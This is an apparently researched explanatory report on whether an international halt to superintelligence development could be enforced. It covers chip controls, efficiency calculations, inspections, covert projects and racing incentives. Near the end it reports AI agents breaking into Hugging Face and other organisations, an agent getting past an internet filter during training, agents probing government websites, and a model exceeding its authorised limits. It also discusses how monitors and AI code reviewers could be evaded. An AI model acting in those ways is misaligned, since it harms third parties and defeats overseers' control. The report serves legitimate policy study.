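New chips would go straight from the factory into the same system. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap yearly production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth, which would limit any overhang. Controlling production is probably the most practical part of the plan, because it depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. But China is developing its own supply chain, and Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for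 Taiwan to sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear material.

The treaty would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. Some of this work could continue under supervision, but members would have to ban the rest and could not fund, teach or publish it. These rules are much less clear, because the main test is whether the work would "materially advance toward" superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want a division of the technical body to rule on doubtful cases. This would help if the division ruled quickly and courts respected its rulings.

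A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The treaty would let members use force as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

### Stages and weak points

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign the treaty, so they sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then notify each other of large training runs and share confidential information about their most powerful systems. Once they had negotiated limits and tested ways of checking them, the full treaty would take effect, and the world would use the halt to work out how to build superintelligence safely. But this route involves the kind of delay that Scher and colleagues warn makes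 a halt harder, since companies would go on installing chips and improving models while the governments built trust.

They name several ways in which the treaty itself could fail:

- A country outside the treaty, or a secret project inside a member state, could build superintelligence anyway.
- A member could break the treaty openly and move fast, using chips that it had been allowed to keep. Destroying all AI chips might add a decade or more to the time it needed, but people would lose the services that run on them.
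- A sudden discovery could slash the compute that a dangerous model needs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.
- Researchers could develop a different kind of AI that needs few specialised chips.
- Governments could use the monitoring to control their own citizens.
- Companies could train a model before the halt that is already able to do dangerous work, including AI research.

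Companies may already have trained a model that could bring superintelligence much closer by doing research. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the AI available that August was not obviously capable enough to do this, but METR has since attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Scher and colleagues concede that once AI can do much of the research, a halt must control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive measures. Their plan to let people keep using existing models while nobody trains better ones looks less safe now than when they proposed it.

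### How many chips does research need?

Peter Barnett, one of the four researchers behind the draft, had already tested whether limits on chips would be enough. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in the main stage of training for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much compute their inventors had used. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations set at the amount that trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, which by Barnett's figures had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

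The treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without inspection, so its chip limits alone would leave much of this research untouched. Barnett did not count failed experiments, which papers rarely report, or the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. The compute used to develop new innovations is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a cap will slow research more. But researchers short of chips would learn to manage with fewer.

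A method invented on a few chips may still need many chips to produce large gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and models of the older design that transformers replaced. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains that did not grow with scale. They estimate that two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, explain 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help most in large training runs.

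If future methods follow this pattern, a cap on compute would also limit how much new ideas can improve capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps growing, so capabilities stagnate once it stops. But they add that the pattern may not hold. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs, and under a cap they would look for methods that suit small ones.

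Gundlach and colleagues had few chips, and Epoch AI points out that they drew conclusions about training runs roughly 100,000 times larger than their biggest experiments. Models much closer to the treaty's limit also provide some evidence. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, roughly a third of what the treaty would allow, yet the newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Better data probably explains part of the gain. A cap would slow progress in methods but is unlikely to stop it.

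### How quickly would a fixed limit wear out?

What a halt would have to control depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that put the yearly reduction at roughly three- or fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold, with a range from 2 to 50 for different families of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a yearly reduction of 16- to 60-fold for *catch-up* progress, the rate at which the cost of matching an existing capability falls.

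These estimates measure slightly different things, and companies rarely publish the data that would settle the matter. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and notes that the guess might change from day to day.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and research continues as before. If efficiency triples every year, it rises by a factor of 243 in five years, and the largest legal training run would then achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency rises sixfold every year, the factor is 7,776 and the equivalent is 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP. According to Barnett, developers used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for the frontier models of 2025. Even at the slower rate, legal models would overtake those in a little over four years.

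The catch-up rate does not belong in this calculation, because distillation lets developers cheaply approach an existing model's capability but not exceed it. The rate still matters because it suggests how soon a small group could reach a level that only the largest companies can reach today.

The technical body could lower the limit each year to compensate. After five years of threefold gains, it would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. The chip limit would have to fall too. Sixteen H100s would need two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP now, but after five years they could produce an equally capable model in three days. To stretch that back to two years, the treaty would have to limit people to a fifteenth of an H100, which is less computing power than a good gaming computer has. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor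 home computers and think it would be wrong to do so. This case is pessimistic because Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains in small training runs, but it shows why a compute limit cannot last on its own.

### What limits on research could add

Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of the earlier level. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would take their money elsewhere. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

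Progress might not fall as far as effort, because the remaining researchers would probably drop their least promising ideas first. If progress is proportional to effort, a 90% cut in effort would slow it to a tenth of its previous rate. If it is proportional to the square root of effort, as in Cotra's calculation about Anthropic, it would slow to about a third. The table applies these assumptions to the 10^24 limit and shows how much compute today's methods would need to match the largest legal run after five years.

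| Progress during the halt | If the normal rate is 3× a year | If the normal rate is 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| About a third as fast (10% of effort, square root) | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| A tenth as fast (10% of effort in proportion, or 1% with the square root) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| A hundredth as fast (1% of effort, in proportion) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

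If limits on research slowed progress to a third of its normal speed, legal models would take roughly 8 to 13 years to overtake the frontier of 2025. At a tenth of the normal speed, they would take 26 to 42 years. Such limits could therefore determine whether a halt lasts a few years or decades.

These figures leave out sudden discoveries and are based on the assumption that research effort depends on the number of people doing it. If a hundred determined researchers kept working during a halt, each with an AI system that could do the work of many more, effort would fall much less than the number of researchers. A lasting halt would then depend heavily on controlling who could run such systems and for what purposes.

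### What a halt could not undo

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. They had published the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of these, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it. Scher and colleagues would not try to stop this, but they would ban large modifications through the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. However, 16 H100s could reach that limit in about 73 days, compared with two years for 10^24 FLOP. The chip rules would therefore protect much less against someone improving a published model than against someone training a new one.

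People can also make an old model more capable without retraining it, for instance by finding better prompts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that individual improvements made after the main stage of training have usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. The draft would restrict research on such techniques if they made general-purpose AI much more capable, but someone could still find a better prompt by accident and easily share it.

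Governments have more power over models whose weights remain secret. Scher suggests preventing the spread of models that can do AI research and restricting chips to running approved models. Companies would have to protect the weights for as long as the halt lasted, because a single theft could put a model permanently in circulation.

Published methods are just as permanent. Researchers everywhere know how a transformer works, and no law can erase that knowledge. The longer a halt is delayed, the more methods researchers will already know when it begins.

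### What would remain legal

Most of what people now do with AI would stay legal under the draft. Companies could keep offering their existing chatbots, and anyone could train small models. Scientists could develop AI for particular tasks, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate. The technical body could approve training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. Members could still trade phones, laptops and other ordinary electronics with one another. This kind of halt would hold back medicine much less than a ban on all AI, though it would still postpone any cures that only superintelligence could find.

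Much safety research could continue too. Each training run in Chen and colleagues' experiments used thousands of times less compute than the amount that would need approval. Safety methods that also make models more capable would be harder to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, was developed partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Officials would have to decide whether each new method like this was safety work or restricted research. If they refused permission whenever they were unsure, they would obstruct the research that the halt was meant to allow time for.

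## Could a halt be verified inside secure and secret laboratories?

If a company let inspectors in, they could probably confirm that it had stopped training large models. They would find it harder to check a state laboratory whose work is classified, and they might never learn that a hidden project existed. Hidden projects matter most, because one could build superintelligence after everyone else had agreed not to.

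*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says cheating should be detected reliably, and before the cheat gains a meaningful advantage. Inspectors have an unusually good chance of detecting nuclear tests this way because explosions shake the ground. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not on track to enter into force, would let inspectors visit the site of an event that remote sensors had picked up. AI research produces no comparable signal. A large data centre uses a lot of electricity, but so do thousands of legal ones, and researchers can test many new ideas on a single machine.

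### Who might cheat, and how inspectors could find out

Scher considers three types of violator in his June 2026 paper on policing a ban on frontier research. A government might run a secret project with tight security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although inspectors would know where to find it and it would usually obey the law. A rogue academic or small group might carry on out of conviction, but would probably make slow progress without a new approach to AI. Scher lists four groups of mechanisms, 28 in all, that could help against these violators.

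| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations | Mostly familiar from other fields, though lie detectors remain unreliable |
| Declared laboratories | 12 | Resident auditors, AI-assisted code review, advance review of research plans, records open to inspectors | Auditors and record-keeping have close precedents, while AI reviewers need more work |
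| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask models to do, a list of approved models | Most need substantial research first |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Protection of model weights and unpublished methods | Company security would probably not withstand a well-resourced state |

Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last row, would help prevent violations but not detect them. Scher ranked the mechanisms by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. He remains unsure how easy verification would be.

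*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and checking that nobody is using undeclared chips. It describes six largely independent ways of doing this. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think that each of the six, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. But they expect violators to be able to get round the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress, so a halt that began soon would depend mostly on the other three.

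### Company laboratories

Inspectors could learn a great deal at a known company by counting its chips, installing cameras, reading its training code and interviewing its staff. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips immediately, and that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has set a good precedent for keeping inspectors on site, having stationed them full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI inspectors would have a vaguer job, because they would have to decide whether a few lines of code amounted to forbidden research.

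Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. One solution is *compute accounting*, in which a company records every job its chips run and inspectors check the records, for instance by repeating a sample of the jobs. The company must then show that the chip time left unaccounted for is too little for a violation. This demands great accuracy at a large site. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million hours of chip time. If inspectors could account for 95% of it, the other 3.6 million hours would still be more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Both sides would also have to trust that the place where the jobs were repeated wouldn't leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

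They prefer a simpler physical limit. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to read any code, and minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. However, the limit would not prevent small experiments within a group.

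Those experiments are one reason for AI-assisted code review. Under Scher's proposal, an AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and would report to inspectors only whether anything looked like forbidden research, such as a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. For a treaty, inspectors would also have to know that the company had submitted all its code, that nobody could trick the reviewing system, and that the system was not trying to sabotage the checks.

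Scher particularly values the review of code for large training runs, because it could also hinder a hidden project. People who had invented a better method on a few secret chips would want to use it on a large, monitored cluster, where reviewers might recognise it as new. They could avoid this check only if they had enough secret chips for a large run.

Even inspectors with full access to a company would miss some things. They could not see an idea that a researcher kept for later, or an experiment run on a machine elsewhere. They could test the company's models for unexplained improvements, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and nobody can yet predict precisely how well a model should perform. The company's own staff may miss things too. OpenAI, for example, traced the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

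### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators a place inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but a model may do harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on how staff monitor and control it. Apollo, which tests models for deception and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, says tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack.

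METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, though separate from the new scheme, show how much access matters. After comparing the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR examined three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. An inspector who looked only at products on sale would have missed these models.

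The public saw much less because of Anthropic's redactions. METR was allowed to say when the company had removed something, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on both commercial and safety grounds. The safety argument is serious, and it would be stronger during a halt, when the spread of better methods could help a hidden project.

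The terms for embedded evaluators caused disagreement for the same reason. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who say that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputes that this is true of all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over whole reports but does redact confidential material. One idea under discussion was for company employees to watch the evaluators as they worked, which would protect trade secrets but might discourage staff from speaking freely.

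Inspectors would depend on laboratory staff to speak openly, and some may already be reluctant to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

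Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

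These arrangements are useful practice for a halt, but much weaker than treaty inspections, because the companies choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Reuters, they praised the access they eventually got, but said that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report. Treaty inspectors would need a right of entry that did not depend on a company's goodwill.

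### Classified state laboratories

A government that took over frontier research would want to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that this would require unprecedented security, and compares the problem with Los Alamos, the wartime town, left off maps, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb. Locked buildings, isolated computers and vetted staff would protect the models, but they would also keep out inspectors, journalists and most of the government. Weaker security would make inspection easier, but a thief might then take a dangerous model to a country that had not joined the halt.

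Security also affects who can stop the work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the American government might run a single national project. She would give the president the power to halt a training run immediately. But she would disconnect the data centres from outside networks, so the president could not shut them down remotely and would have to send the order to a designated person inside. She suggests that this person avoid contact with the model in case it has learned to manipulate people. If the people in control ignored the order or lied about carrying it out, officials outside might not find out for some time.

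Hastings-Woodhouse also wants junior technical staff to be able to stop a run. Prolonging the stop would require approval from progressively more senior people. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line. Staff would also need legal protection. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger may be hard to prove when experts disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. All these measures would help a government control its own project, but would not give a rival government evidence that the project had stopped.

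A foreign inspector at a declared but classified site might see the building, the power supply and the cooling equipment, and might be allowed to count the chips. The models, the methods and the purpose of the work would normally stay hidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, protects military secrets through *managed access*, which lets the host of a challenge inspection remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples, but in an AI laboratory nearly all the evidence is on the computers.

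Technology may eventually reduce this conflict. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed environment, which could let two governments agree on a test and see its result without seeing the model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state. Until better ones exist, governments could accept cruder checks. For example, inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power without learning anything about its models, but the owner then can't use the chips. Limiting groups of chips to slow connections with each other would let the owner keep some use of them, although inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had changed the wiring.

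### Projects nobody has declared

Investigators would have to find an undeclared laboratory before they could inspect it. They would have to start from traces such as missing chips, unusual purchases or specialists who had changed jobs without explanation, or from someone willing to talk. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for his scheme.

He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find covert projects, and neither needs new technology. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with anonymity and asylum for informants and their families. Scher and colleagues point out that people in a covert project may themselves fear superintelligence, which would give them an unusually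 strong reason to report the project. But Scher and colleagues also warn that governments might see the payments as bribes for their citizens to betray them.

Intelligence agencies can watch for the movement of chips, money and people. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed monitoring by satellites and other national means, and forbade each side from interfering with it. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rely on its members for such intelligence but would not require them to gather any. In practice, a few countries would have most of the power to detect cheating, and they might prefer not to reveal their sources.

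Investigators who suspect a site need a way to get inside. Scher proposes international search warrants, which might be approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent. Researchers usually keep notes and records, so a search could find evidence even if the chips were gone. The closest precedent is the *challenge inspection* under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can request one at short notice, anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse.

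Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search the world for data centres, because few companies can make the chips and a large training run can be spread across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, however, claims that a combination of methods would make such a scattered run highly unlikely to stay secret. A run on that scale needs many sites and a lot of traffic between them, but eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett studied, and Scher says he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. So inspectors may have a reasonable chance of finding a large secret training run but very little chance of finding the research that precedes it.

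### The record of hidden weapons programmes

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and then broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for years. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992.

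This history weakens the hope that a very large secret must leak quickly, because this one was kept for fourteen years in a country that punished disclosure severely. It also supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, since one well-placed defector revealed more than years of outside observation. It does not show that inspections fail, because the convention had no inspectors.

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. But the inspectors checked the material that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere on the site and at other plants. Part of the programme used a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and few analysts were looking for it. Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War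 and had to accept much wider searches.

Governments responded in 1997 with stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency access to more places and lets it collect environmental samples. These samples can contain uranium particles years after the work has ended. Because such samples can't show that a computer once trained a model, AI inspectors would gain less from a late visit than nuclear inspectors do.

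The Manhattan Project's security worked far better against the American public than against Soviet intelligence, which is encouraging for verification by intelligence agencies but not for public oversight. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom did not know what they were making. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, after nearly three months as vice-president. Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience, left Los Alamos in 1944 when it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, and he kept the secret. But Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, sent detailed reports to Moscow. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that Western papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, guessed why, and warned Stalin. An analyst would learn less from missing papers today, because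 AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

The chemical weapons treaty has worked well for declared weapons. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even after the treaty organisation's own investigators blamed Syria, a member since 2013, for further chemical attacks. To request one, a government must publicly accuse another, and it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. An AI treaty could make short-notice visits routine, with some sites chosen at random, so that a visit did not imply an accusation.

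### What are the odds of catching a covert project?

Several mediocre detection methods can work well together. Suppose whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, chip records, financial records and inspections each have a 20% chance per year of exposing a covert project. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it in a given year is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of exposure is about 67%. Over two years, the chance of exposure rises to about 89%.

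The methods are unlikely to be independent, though, because a government that is good at keeping secrets will probably frustrate several of them at once, while a careless one will leave evidence for all of them. Suppose that half of all projects are well hidden and half are badly hidden, and that each method has a 5% chance per year of detecting a well-hidden project and a 35% chance of detecting a badly hidden one. The average is still 20%, but the combined chance of exposure falls to 56% over one year and 69% over two. The second year adds less because most of the projects still undetected by then are well hidden.

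Detection must also come early enough for governments to respond. The table shows the chance of exposing a project before it finishes and, in the last column, at least six months before it finishes.

| Time the project needs | Independent methods | Well and badly hidden projects | The same, with six months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 43% | 39% | 0% |
| 1 year | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| 2 years | 89% | 69% | 64% |
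| 3 years | 96% | 77% | 73% |

Under the optimistic assumptions behind the draft treaty's chip limit, a project with 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the top of the range for frontier models in 2025, in about four months. Preparations would take longer and might give investigators their best chance of detecting the project, because it would have to obtain chips, power and staff. If it had collected them before the halt began, investigators would lose much of that chance. Delaying chip tracking therefore makes a future halt harder to verify, even if no treaty is close now.

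All the percentages for individual methods are invented. The Soviet programme suggests that 20% may be too high for a closed country, because a project with a 67% chance of exposure every year would survive for fourteen years only about once in six million attempts. Western governments had suspicions long before 1989, but suspicions are not enough if other countries demand proof before they act.

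Investigators can also report violations that never happened. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American agencies reported that it had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. They relied almost entirely on an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. Several reports that rest on one source can look like independent confirmation. And if each of five independent methods had a 5% chance per year of raising a false alarm about a given country, about eleven of fifty innocent countries would face at least one false alarm each year. Inspectors would need a quick way to clear innocent countries, or governments would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

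### When machines do the research

Automation would weaken the methods that depend on people. If each person in a secret project had a one in a thousand chance per year of revealing it, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 63% chance per year of being revealed by at least one of them. With 50 staff and AI systems doing the rest of the work, the chance would be 5%. A small group is also easier to select for loyalty.

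Automating AI research could make it easier to inspect on declared chips. A human researcher can think about forbidden work at home, but an AI system reasons on chips, where inspectors could examine a record of its reasoning. Classifiers, programs that sort text by its content, could search what people ask a model to do and how it answers. AI companies already use them to detect prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the classifiers covered every relevant chip would be much harder, and a few unmonitored machines could be enough to run a capable model. Users might also disguise what they were doing.

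Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024, given a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would also work only if a covert project couldn't remove the refusals from its copy of the system.

Scher also proposes stopping developers from making models good enough to do AI research. A treaty might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training material and set a maximum score on tests of research skill. But testers cannot yet determine the most a model can do, and these limits would come too late for the models Anthropic already uses in its research.

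Until AI can do most of the research, a covert project needs experts and chips, and investigators can look for either. Once AI can do that research, the project needs chips and a copy of a capable model instead of experts. Scher doubts that companies could protect their models from a well-resourced state, so a hidden project might begin with a stolen one. Governments would then have a strong reason to protect the remaining models with security that makes inspection difficult.

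## Will companies and governments agree to stop?

Even if inspectors could verify a halt, rivals would first have to agree to one. Mint gives the usual objection that the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to sustain a pause, even if one were feasible. The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous each side believes the race is.

### The incentive to race

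Suppose that two rivals have both halted, and give that outcome a value of zero. If one of them resumes and builds superintelligence safely, it gains an advantage worth 10. If the attempt kills everyone, it loses 100. When the probability of extinction is *p*, breaking the halt pays if

(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × 100

which is true for any *p* below 1/11, or about 9%. A rival who puts the risk at 5% expects to gain 4.5 by breaking the halt, while one who puts it at 20% expects to lose 12.

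To work out what a rival should do if the other is already racing, suppose also that falling behind a successful competitor means a loss of 10, and that the risk is a fifth higher when both race because each takes less care. If both succeed, neither gains an advantage. The table shows what one rival can expect.

| Believed risk with one racer | Both halt | Race while the other halts | Halt while the other races | Both race |
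|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +4.5 | −14.5 | −6 |
| 10% | 0 | −1 | −19 | −12 |
| 20% | 0 | −12 | −28 | −24 |
| 40% | 0 | −34 | −46 | −48 |

At 5%, each rival does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up at −6 when they could have had zero. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. At 10% or 20%, each prefers to halt if the other halts and to race if the other races. This is an *assurance problem*, in which two governments that both want to stop may still race because neither trusts the other. Above a third, in this example, each does better by halting even if the other races.

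The more dangerous the rivals think the race is, the less they need to trust each other. If they put the danger at 20%, halting is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 25% likely to halt too. At 10%, it would have to be almost 88% sure. Better evidence of the danger could therefore make up for some weaknesses in verification.

These numbers are invented, and the value of winning matters as much as the risk. If winning were worth 50 instead of 10, breaking a halt would be worthwhile at any risk below a third. Donald Trump seems to value winning very highly. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November, using the initials of "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The rivals may also disagree about the risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers,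 the median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question, one below the 9% threshold and one above it. A government that believes the risk is 20% has little reason to trust one that believes it is 5%.

Adding rivals makes agreement harder. If each of five companies has an independent 90% chance of keeping to a halt, the chance that all five do is 59%.

### What companies have done

Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The middle rows of the table support the same choice for a company that expects others to race. But if every company adopted this rule, only a company far ahead of all the others would stop, so no more than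 one would.

Some AI industry employees want more restraint. Some argued for pacing in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and others have endorsed a legal ban on superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer not speaking for his employer, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the present course.

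On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic and OpenAI made firm promises only to admit evaluators, which did not require either company to slow down. Coordinating the pace is harder, partly because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break American competition law unless the government approved it.

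Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried on 22 November. He wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry needed to leave its "default path". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who noticed that Wang neither offered to slow Meta down nor asked the government to do so. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a deal with China.

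### Why the company pauses were not a halt

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. The two-week pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. METR's later review of newly trained models showed that Anthropic's other work had continued.

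OpenAI began a broader pause in late September. The company said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected it with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming training, saying it would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

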